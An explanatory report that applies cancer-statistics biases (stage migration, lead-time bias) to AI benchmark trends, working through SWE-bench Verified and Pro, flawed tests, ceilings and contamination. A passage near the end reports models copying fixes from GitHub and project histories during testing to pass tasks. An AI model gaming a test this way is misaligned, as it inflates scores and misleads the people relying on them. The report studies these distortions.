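# Stage migration and lead-time bias in AI benchmark trends: when scores rise because the testing changed

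## Two errors from cancer statistics and their counterparts in AI testing

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on well-known benchmarks tend to rise each year, often because models have improved, as most people assume. But scores also depend on the test, which can change. Developers replace tasks, correct answer keys, give models better tools or more room to work, and run the test earlier or later. Any of these changes can raise or lower a score even when the model stays the same.

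Cancer researchers ran into this problem decades earlier with survival rates, and they named two of the resulting errors stage migration and lead-time bias.

### The lung cancer patients of 1977

*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985), the classic account, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients first treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors use the TNM system to stage such patients by the tumor itself (T), whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes (N), and whether it has formed metastases (M), which are growths in distant organs. A higher stage means a worse outlook. The 1977 patients were more likely to be alive after six months, both as a whole group and within each of the three main stages, which appeared to show two decades of medical progress.

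The 1977 patients had also gone through many imaging procedures that did not exist for the earlier group, and these revealed symptomless metastases that doctors in the 1950s would have missed. A patient with such a metastasis would have counted as a "good" stage case in 1955 and as a "bad" stage case in 1977. These patients did worse than the rest of the good stage but better than the rest of the bad stage, so moving them from one to the other raised the survival rates of both. Survival rose in every stage "without any change in individual outcomes", as Feinstein and colleagues put it.

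To check, they ignored the scans and grouped patients by symptoms. A new scanner doesn't change whether someone has been losing weight or coughing up blood, so a symptom group meant the same thing in 1977 as in 1955. Grouped this way, the two cohorts had similar survival.

Moving patients between stages cannot change the survival of all patients taken together, yet the 1977 group also did better overall. The study attributes this to a "zero-time shift", meaning that the later patients entered the records at a more favorable point in their illness. Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999), in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*, explain that survival statistics count from the date of diagnosis, so a test that finds the disease before symptoms appear lengthens measured survival without lengthening life. The zero-time shift is therefore lead-time bias, and the 1977 data contained both errors.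 The stage-by-stage tables that statisticians use to guard against the effect of earlier diagnosis were themselves open to stage migration.

Newspapers covered the study the day it appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) said some reported gains in cancer survival "may be statistical mirages".

### How both averages can rise

The study's title refers to a joke attributed to the humorist Will Rogers, that the people who left Oklahoma for California during the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages rise whenever the people who move are below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. Suppose five patients live 36, 30, 12, 10 and 2 months after diagnosis. Old scans put the first three in the early stage and the other two in the late stage. New scans find a hidden metastasis in the 12-month patient, who moves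 to the late stage.

| Group | Mean survival, old scans | Mean survival, new scans |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 26 months (36, 30, 12) | 33 months (36, 30) |
| Late stage | 6 months (10, 2) | 8 months (12, 10, 2) |
| All five patients | 18 months | 18 months |

Both means rose even though no patient lived longer. This happens whenever the patient who moves has a survival time below the mean of the group they leave and above the mean of the group they join. If the first group has n members with mean A, the second has m members with mean B, and the patient's survival time is x, the first mean rises by (A − x)/(n − 1) and the second by (x − B)/(m + 1). In this example, the increases are 14/2 = 7 months and 6/3 = 2 months.

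The overall mean in the bottom row stays at 18 months only because it counts each patient once. Averaging the two stage means with equal weight would give a rise from 16 to 20.5 months. An AI benchmark that reports the unweighted average of its category scores can mislead in the same way if anyone moves tasks between categories.

The cleanest measurement of the effect in real patients is a 1990 study by Pfister, Wells, Chan and Feinstein, which Testa and colleagues summarize. Pfister's team staged the same lung cancer patients twice, first with only the old kind of diagnostic data and then with everything available, so any difference had to come from the staging. About 15% of patients moved out of stages I and II into stage III. The share of patients alive after six months went up in all three stages: by six percentage points in stage I (83% to 89%), one point in stage II (61% to 62%) and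 five points in stage III (39% to 44%).

In that study, 25% of patients changed stage under a finer, five-stage system, since more boundaries give more chances to cross one. The apparent improvement in survival came from reclassifying the same patients, with no change in when they died, and its size depended heavily on the statistic. In stage I of the finer system, six-month survival rose by six percentage points, while median survival rose from 31.6 to 46.9 months, a gain of nearly half.

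The effect persists despite better statistics. *Positron emission tomography and improved survival in patients with lung cancer* (2008) compared 12,395 patients with non-small cell lung cancer from before and after the introduction of PET scanning, which is very sensitive to tumor spread. According to *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, the comparison supported stage migration as the explanation for better survival in stages III and IV.

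Incentives can also cause stage migration. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* discusses a quality metric used to judge lung surgeons by how thoroughly they examine lymph nodes. A more thorough search finds more hidden spread and moves those patients from the node-negative group to the node-positive group, and survival then improves in both. The registry studies cited in support of the metric sort patients by stage, so they would show a benefit whether or not the extra searching helped anyone. Measuring survival in the whole cohort avoids this problem.

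### Starting the clock earlier

Lead-time bias can appear in a single patient's survival time. Suppose a man dies of cancer at 68. If he is diagnosed at 65, after going to a doctor with symptoms, he has survived three years. If a screening test finds the same tumor at 62, he has survived six. He dies on the same day either way, but with the earlier diagnosis he counts as a survivor in five-year survival statistics. The three years between the two possible diagnoses are the lead time.

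The same thing can happen to a whole population. In 1985 a congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, whether the reported gains against cancer were real. GAO's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) describes a hypothetical cancer that always kills ten years after onset. In 1950 most patients see a doctor when symptoms appear in year six, and so live about four more years. After a campaign for regular checkups begins in 1960, doctors find most cases in year four. By 1965 most of these patients have survived five years past diagnosis, although everyone still dies in year ten.

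Statisticians can try to correct for lead-time bias by estimating each patient's lead time and subtracting it from the observed survival, a method that Catalog of Bias' *Lead time bias* attributes to Duffy and colleagues. On data from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, the corrected survival curve lay below the raw one, so the raw curve would have made screening look better than it was. The correction is only as good as the estimate, since nobody observes when a screened patient would otherwise have gone to the doctor.

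Two related errors come up often enough to need a definition. Length bias is the apparent survival benefit that arises because screening tends to catch slower-growing cancers, as the Catalog of Bias defines it. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. Prostate cancer shows why these matter: GAO estimated that the men who die of it each year are less than 1% of those who have malignant cells in the gland, so there is an enormous reserve of harmless cases for a more active search to find. (The usual remedy is to look at deaths in the whole population instead of survival after diagnosis, though the National Cancer Institute reports that large survival gains can mislead even experienced doctors.)

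GAO looked at 12 cancers over the period from 1950 to 1982 and concluded that patients really did live longer in 11 of them, though often by less than the published rates suggested. Some of the improvement was real even in lung cancer. Small-cell lung cancer was invariably fatal in 1950, but by 1982 chemotherapy kept roughly 8 to 10% of those patients alive for five years. This is reasonably consistent with the 1985 finding of no gain by symptom group, because the patients saved by chemotherapy were only about 1.5% of all lung cancer patients, which would be hard to see in six-month survival, and part of the improvement may have come after 1977.

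GAO did not estimate the size of the biases. The federal health department complained that without such estimates, readers could get a skewed picture. GAO rejected the criticism, but the department had a point. Knowing that a survival rate is inflated is of limited use without knowing whether the inflation accounts for a tenth of the gain or nearly all of it. People who test AI models need the same kind of estimate, and it is easier for them to get because a model can often take both the old test and the new one.

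### What goes into a benchmark score

When a company announces that its model scores 62% on a benchmark, it usually means that the model got 62% of the tasks right. The tasks might be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults to repair in real software. The score depends on the testing as well as the model, just as a student's exam result depends partly on the paper, the marker, the time limit and whether calculators were allowed.

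Here, "protocol" means everything about a test except the model. It includes the tasks, which are the most visible part, as well as the grading, the harness and the token budget. Grading may rely on an answer key, automatic software checks, a human judge or another AI model. The harness, which many AI researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that runs the model on a task. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so the harness gives it instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and feeds the results back so that the model can take another step. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write while attempting a task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a larger budget can reason for longer and try more approaches.

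The last part is the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any single try, and that tries are independent. Under a protocol that allows one attempt, it scores 50%. Under a protocol that allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A reader who saw only the two scores could not tell that they came from the same model.

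Grading can matter nearly as much. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) studied how results on individual test items change when a customer switches between versions of a commercial language model. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the verdict on a switch depended on how strictly the grader treated format. A correct answer in the wrong format is a failure if another program has to read it, but a human reader might not care. Strict and lenient grading are both reasonable, and they give different scores.

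The same work also shows that an average score can rise while results on some items get worse, much as the survival rate for all patients can hold steady while the rate within every stage changes. It ran each item 50 times to separate real changes from luck, over nine combinations of model switch and benchmark. The overall score improved in six of the nine, but in those six, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items.

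*BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, divides a benchmark's life cycle into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Many of the problems discussed here start with maintenance, because fixing a broken task improves the benchmark but makes its new scores harder to compare with its old ones. Retirement tends to follow saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A benchmark can also degrade through contamination, which occurs when its tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it was supposed to work out.

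### Splitting a score change in two

Write S(model, protocol) for the score that a given model gets under a given protocol. A typical trend line compares an old model under the old protocol with a new model under the new one, so the observed change is S(new, new) − S(old, old), where the first word in each bracket refers to the model and the second to the protocol. Both things changed at once. To pull them apart, add and subtract the score of the old model under the new protocol:

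S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same test, and the second, the protocol effect, compares one model's results on two tests. Measuring the protocol effect requires a same-model re-run, which means testing one unchanged model under both the old and new protocols. The 1990 lung cancer study did the medical equivalent by staging one set of patients twice.

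The protocol effect can be negative. If a maintainer replaces easy tasks with hard ones, the old model scores lower on the new test. The observed change then understates how much the models improved, so correcting for the change in testing makes progress look faster.

There is a complication, which is that the answer can depend on the order of the subtraction. One could just as well have gone through the new model under the old protocol:

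S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The protocol effect is still the second bracket, but it is now measured on the new model. The scores below are invented for a case where the new protocol adds a tool that the newer model uses much better than the older one does.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 45 |
| New model | 55 | 70 |

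The score rose by 70 − 40 = 30 points. The new protocol adds 5 points to the old model's score, which leaves 25 points attributable to the better model. It adds 15 points to the new model's score, which leaves 15. The two splits differ by 10 points because the new model gains 10 points more from the new protocol than the old model does. If both models had gained 5 points from it, the splits would agree.

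Both splits are valid. The first shows how the old model would have scored on the new test, and the second shows how many points the new model would lose on the old one. Averaging them gives 10 points for the protocol and 20 for the model, but it hides the most interesting fact in the table, that the tool added three times as many points to the new model's score as to the old model's. The rest of this report uses the first order by default. Where only the second is available, it helps to know in which direction the results are likely to differ.

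Some real scores show that this is a practical worry. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI "scientists" built around a synthetic biobank, scores models out of 100. As a check, it also rescored the recorded runs of nine models without the points for phenotype, which lowered the maximum to 90. The runs were the same, so only the scoring rule changed. Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 39.98 to 33.24, a loss of 6.74 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 35.38 to 32.33, a loss of 3.05.

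A careless comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol's score under the shorter rule with Opus 5's under the full rule would show a gap of 7.65 points. If the effect of changing the rule is measured on GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule accounts for 3.05 points, or two fifths of the gap, and the difference between the models for 4.60. If it is measured on Opus 5, the rule accounts for 6.74 points, or almost nine tenths, and the difference between the models for 0.91. That 0.91-point difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.64 to 5.46.

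All nine models kept their rank in the overall averages. A change in scoring can remove most of the gap between first and second place without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking is weak reassurance about a trend.

Even without the protocol effect, the remaining change can reflect more than ability. If the new model saw the answers in training, contamination inflates the first bracket and looks just like improvement. Random variation between runs affects both brackets. Sometimes the re-run is impossible because a company has withdrawn the old model or the old harness no longer works. If the new model can still be run on the old test, the second form of the equation gives an answer. If neither crossover is possible, researchers can only bound the protocol effect from indirect evidence.

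### What, how and when

Changes to a test fall into three groups, each with a counterpart in cancer statistics. The counterparts are analogies that fit some rows better than others, and the medical terms are not standard in AI evaluation.

| What changes | In AI testing | Nearest relative in cancer statistics |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Tasks that developers add, remove or re-sort by difficulty | Stage migration, length bias |
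| How it is tested | Grading, harness, token budget, number of attempts | New scanners and new staging rules |
| When it is tested | The date of testing, or the event that starts the clock | Lead-time bias |

Stage migration in the strict sense occurs in AI testing when tasks move between difficulty bands. Suppose a model solves three "easy" tasks 95%, 85% and 45% of the time, and two "hard" ones 30% and 15%. A reviewer then reclassifies the 45% task as hard. The easy average rises from 75% to 90% and the hard average from 22.5% to 30%, while the average over all five tasks stays at 54%.

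More often the overall score changes too, because tasks enter or leave the benchmark. Part of that change is the mix effect, the share that comes from a different proportion of easy and hard tasks. A model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones scores 60% on an even mix and 78% when four fifths of the tasks are easy, though its average in each difficulty band is the same. This is close to the reverse of the Will Rogers case, in which the band averages change but the total doesn't. A reader who sees only the headline score will miss the Will Rogers effect and mistake the mix effect for a change in the model's ability.

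The closest medical parallel to a change in how a model is tested is a revision of the rules for staging cancer. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* found that 11.9% of patients changed stage when the seventh edition of the TNM staging system replaced the sixth. Survival in stages I and II shifted purely because of this reclassification, while stages III and IV showed no such change. The new rules also predicted patients' outcomes better than the old ones, so the revision was a good idea even though it made survival figures from before and after it hard to compare. Correcting a faulty answer key can likewise improve a benchmark while making its new scores hard to compare with its old ones.

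AI can seem to master a benchmark faster than it mastered earlier ones merely because researchers started counting from a different date, even though the scores are unchanged.

Benchmark revisions rarely make only one kind of change. A new version may have different tasks, a stricter grader and a larger token budget, and a single re-run of the same model measures only their combined effect. Separating the effects requires changing one thing at a time, and the order can matter because the changes can reinforce each other.

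## SWE-bench Verified: removing bad tasks, then outliving the answer key

SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI models can repair software, has several versions with similar names. The full set dates from 2023. Lite is an easier subset, Verified is a subset that human reviewers screened in 2024, and Pro is a harder successor built mostly from other software. The same model can score twice as high on one version as on another, so a chart that mixes them is hard to read.

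### How the hidden tests work

The tasks come from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss shared code. Users report faults as "issues". A developer who fixes one submits the change as a "pull request", usually with tests to show that it works. SWE-bench collects resolved issues from 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading. A model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code. Grading software runs two sets of tests that the model has never seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the developer's fix, so it shows whether the fault is gone. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the edit broke anything else. The edit, called a patch, counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

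But a developer wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix. In one task, from the machine learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, using the exact words developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read. A model could fully resolve the user's complaint and still fail, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

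### The 2024 review

To find such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or higher. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other problems, which sometimes overlapped.

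That is a very strict filter, and OpenAI admitted it was probably "overzealous". If each of three reviewers independently rejected a sound task one time in five, they would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the sound tasks. OpenAI preferred losing some sound tasks to keeping bad ones. From the remaining tasks, it included as many of the longer ones as it could and chose the rest at random to make up the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

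With Agentless, then the best open-source harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. The model was the same in both runs, so the 17.2-point difference is a protocol effect.

A rough calculation shows what sort of tasks went out. If the 500 tasks stand for everything the reviewers passed, then 31.7% of the full set had a success rate of 33.2%, and the remaining 68.3% must account for the rest of the 16 points:

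(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 ≈ 8%

GPT-4o had apparently been solving about one in twelve of the tasks that the reviewers removed, so not all of those tasks were impossible.

### Easier tasks or fairer tasks?

The score could have doubled because the reviewers removed the hard tasks, a mix effect that OpenAI checked for. The reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take a developer, which sorted the tasks into four difficulty bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. A mix effect would leave the score within each band unchanged, whereas removing impossible tasks from every band should raise it.

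The invented numbers below illustrate both patterns. In the full set, 60% of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Half of the tasks in each group have tests that no honest solution can pass. Of the tasks that can be solved honestly, the model solves 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| Set of tasks | Share of easy tasks | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
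|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Subset with more easy tasks | 90% | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Full set minus the impossible tasks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 44% |

OpenAI averaged the results of several harnesses in each difficulty band. Scores within the bands were about the same on Lite as on the full set, as in the second row, so Lite's higher totals came from its mix of easy and hard tasks. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, as in the third row. The rise was clearest in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks.

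The published figures are also enough to bound part of the mix effect. In the full set, 77.8% of tasks would take less than an hour, compared with about 91% in Verified. This shift would raise the score most if GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks. In that case, its 16% on the full set means it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones, and the same rate on Verified's mix would give 18.7%. The shift across the one-hour line therefore explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points. A shift between the two shorter bands could add to that, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

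The check still leaves a gap because the reviewers had to estimate difficulty as if the task had no problems. Their time estimates therefore leave out the work of figuring out what a vague issue is asking for. Suppose that none of the easy tasks in the example is impossible, but half are vague, and the model solves 10% of the vague ones and 50% of the clear ones. Its score on easy tasks is 30%. Removing the vague half raises it to 50%, even though the bands are unchanged and no task was impossible. Real programmers have to deal with vague requests all the time, so this part of the rise comes from making the job narrower. Brand and Denain (2025) make a similar point in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They say the screening leaves a biased sample of real work, in which the issue is clear and the solution well defined.

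The bands are also imprecise. According to Brand and Denain, the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks is a tiny sample, and the engineers may not have known the code. But if a band holds tasks of such different lengths, a filter can make the band easier by removing its harder tasks. OpenAI also helped build new software for running the tests at about the same time, because the old set-up sometimes failed correct patches for unrelated reasons. Fixing that would raise scores in every band too.

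So the within-band rise rules out the simplest version of the mix effect, but it doesn't show whether the removed tasks were impossible or merely unclear. GPT-4o's 8% score on those tasks suggests they included both.

### The 2026 audit and an implied ceiling

Verified became the standard benchmark for AI companies to report when they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

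OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the issue. The other seven had assorted problems.

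One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature use the type hints in the code. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, and they crash before checking anything if that function doesn't exist. OpenAI's example of wide tests is a task from the mathematics library sympy. The original pull request fixed three separate issues and the tests cover all three, but the model gets the text of only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

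If nobody can solve the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, and every other task is sound, the highest possible score on Verified without that knowledge is (500 − 82) / 500, or 83.6%. Both assumptions are shaky. The true ceiling might be lower, because OpenAI did not look for flaws in the 362 tasks that o3 could solve. It might also be higher, since a test that rejects many correct fixes still accepts some, and a model may happen to write one of those. Still, with the best models at 80.9%, a ceiling of 83.6% looked like a good explanation for the slowdown.

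OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and told others to do the same. Scores then rose past the ceiling. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card (the technical report that comes with a new model). Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 1 on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models independently. Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that provides little more than a command line, so elaborate software around the model can't explain that score.

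Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it solved 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list of flawed ones, it must also have solved at least 67 of the 82 on the list. Sixteen models from eight developers score above 83.6% on the same leaderboard, which is the highest score a model could get without solving any of the listed tasks.

A chart that starts with GPT-4o's 16% on the full set and ends with Opus 5's 97.0% on Verified shows a gain of 81 points. The change of tasks accounts for 17.2 of those points, or about a fifth, based on the protocol effect measured on GPT-4o. The other 63.8 points are the difference between two models on the same 500 tasks, but with different harnesses. The choice of harness can change scores substantially, as GPT-4's range of 2.7% to 28.3% on Lite shows. Contamination may also account for a good deal of the 63.8 points.

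Some published scores cover fewer than the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks would not run. Epoch AI leaves out 16 in its own tests. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but the actual effect is likely much smaller, because models elsewhere have solved 11 of the 16.

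### Did the models remember the answers?

SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to contamination. Its issues, fixes and tests are all public, and half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so the training data of any model trained on public code probably includes many of them.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark. One was from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model implemented the parameter after its written reasoning stated that Django had added one of this name "around 4.1 or 4.2". It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without memorizing the benchmark, but a developer working on the issue at the time could not have read those notes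 because that version didn't exist yet.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in its own and other companies' models. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the solution, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much task information the answers revealed, and people reviewed the worst cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number, and its answer included the line numbers of the change.

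These probes show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't measure how much that raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of coaxing may not recall it during an ordinary attempt, or may solve the task without needing to.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected scores. For each attempt, a Claude-based checker compared the model's patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any of its models looked suspicious, and scored the models again. At its reference threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of tasks depending on the benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified,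 most of the original 13.1-point lead remained.

This is good evidence that copying whole solutions does not explain the gain. It is weaker evidence about the flawed tasks, where a model may need to have memorized only a name or an error message and can write the rest itself. Every patch that passes the pylint tests has to contain "get_annotation", whether the model memorized the name or guessed it, so comparing the patch with the original fix can't show which happened. Anthropic also found one possible sign of memorization. As it put the suspicious tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level, as would be expected if Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder ones.

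Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the contamination argument altogether. Press (2026) argues that models can't be memorizing the answers, because they score close to zero when a benchmark of this kind first appears, even though the data is already public. Those low scores do show that having the data in training is not enough by itself to score well. But they came from earlier models, and OpenAI's probes show that later ones remember some of these fixes in detail.

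### Was the audit too strict?

The ceiling may always have been higher than 83.6%. Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were invalid, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. They checked by hand 40 of the tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and found 14 bad ones. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6%, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

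The auditors also tried to be strict. In one task they rejected, the issue is about negative hours, but the tests also cover negative minutes. A careful programmer might handle both, so some tasks that fail an audit are still solvable. This only partly explains the later scores, because 97.0% is above even the lenient end of the auditors' range.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) also gives direct evidence that Verified contains bad tests. Two AI models read the issue and the tests for every task and judged whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. The models agreed that one would in 117 of the 500 tasks, more than OpenAI had found. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

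They then checked the verdicts by running code. They collected 2,186 failed patches on the flagged tasks from the top 30 systems on the public leaderboard, had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the issue had left open, and ran the patches again. Of these, 61% passed. Weaker tests pass more patches even when the original tests were fair, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Some of those patches are surely wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. Even so, the original tests seem to have rejected many correct patches.

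Their results also show how unusual the newest scores are. On average, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. A model that solved every unflagged task and 31% of the flagged ones would score about 84%. To reach 97.0%, Opus 5 must have solved at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks, or 87%. Either it is far better than those 30 systems at working out what an unfair test requires, or it has memorized more of the solutions.

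### What SWE-bench Pro shows about guessing

Aggarwal and Hu leave open whether a model that passes an unfair test has guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code, or recalled it from training. All three happen. Both judges flagged four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had counted as fair, for details like an exact error message. Nearly every top system passes those tasks, so models often make the same choices as the original developers. A model trained on a lot of Django code might be very good at predicting what Django's developers would do next, without remembering any particular fix.

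SWE-bench Pro offers a way to look into this, because models have memorized less of it. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. OpenAI ran its contamination probes on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix, so it recommended Pro as a replacement.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after about five months. The best score on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reported that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

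The same ceiling calculation works for Pro if we don't count broken tasks whose tests are too weak, since those tasks are easier to pass and don't lower the ceiling. The two reviews then imply ceilings of about 77% and 75%. The best score on Pro was 3 to 5 points above these, whereas Opus 5 exceeded the ceiling on Verified by more than 13 points. If models passed unfair tests mainly by guessing well, they should have exceeded both ceilings by similar amounts. The excess was larger on Verified, the more contaminated benchmark, which suggests that models relied on memory.

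Even the smaller excess on Pro may be partly due to models looking up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' own change histories. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe one leading model that copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The 114 lost tasks account for almost 16 points of its score. Looking up answers inflates a score just as contamination does, but it is easier to prevent. Epoch AI, for instance, runs Verified with no network access and deletes all the project history after the date of the issue.

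The repairs to Pro are the most direct test of guessing. For each flagged task, engineers decided whether the instructions omitted something the tests required. If so, they added the requirement without revealing how to meet it, and a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text. In one task, a program that lists installed applications had to report "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". Every system failed until the instructions mentioned the suffix, and then all of them passed. Dan and colleagues report results for 27 such repairs. Before the repairs, 18 of the 27 tasks had not been solved by any system they tested, including Opus 5. Afterwards, every leading system solved 15.

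On Pro, Opus 5 could not guess the missing detail in at least two thirds of these cases, yet on Verified it passed at least four fifths of the tasks that OpenAI called flawed. The comparison is a bit unfair to Opus 5, because the auditors found some of the 27 tasks by looking for reasonable patches that had failed. The projects also differ. Still, the comparison makes pure guessing look like an unlikely explanation for 97.0%.

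Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of these. It had scored 79.2% on the original Pro, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 64.6% to 95.5%, according to the same two sources. These gains of about 20 and 31 points only approximate the effect of the protocol change, because the harnesses and settings were not identical. They are also net figures, since the new version blocks copying, which lowers scores, and repairs bad tasks, which raises them. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 14.6 points to 3.9, partly because both models are now close to the maximum score.

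### Scores by difficulty band

Vals AI publishes results for each of the 2024 difficulty bands, with nearly all models run in the same minimal harness. The table leaves out the band of more than four hours, which has only three tasks. It also includes scores on the repaired Pro from Dan and colleagues for every model except GPT-5, which they did not test.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | All of Verified | Pro V2 |
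|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 79.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97% | 94% | 98% | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% | 99.4% |

The tasks did not change between GPT-5 and Opus 5, so none of the 28-point difference is a mix effect. The gain is 14 points in the shortest band, 32 in the middle one and 64 in the longest, but GPT-5 also left the most room for improvement on the longest tasks. As a share of GPT-5's failures, the gains are similar in every band, at 88%, 91% and 86%. Much better programming could produce that pattern, but so could memorizing most of the answers, regardless of how long the tasks would have taken to solve.

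Sonnet 5 does no better than GPT-5 on the shortest tasks, but it solves almost three times as many of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Its failure rates are fairly even across the time bands, at 16%, 23% and 24%. A strong programmer without inside knowledge would show roughly this pattern on a benchmark where about a sixth of the tasks are unfair, with some in every band. Sonnet 5's total of 79.6% is just under the 83.6% ceiling.

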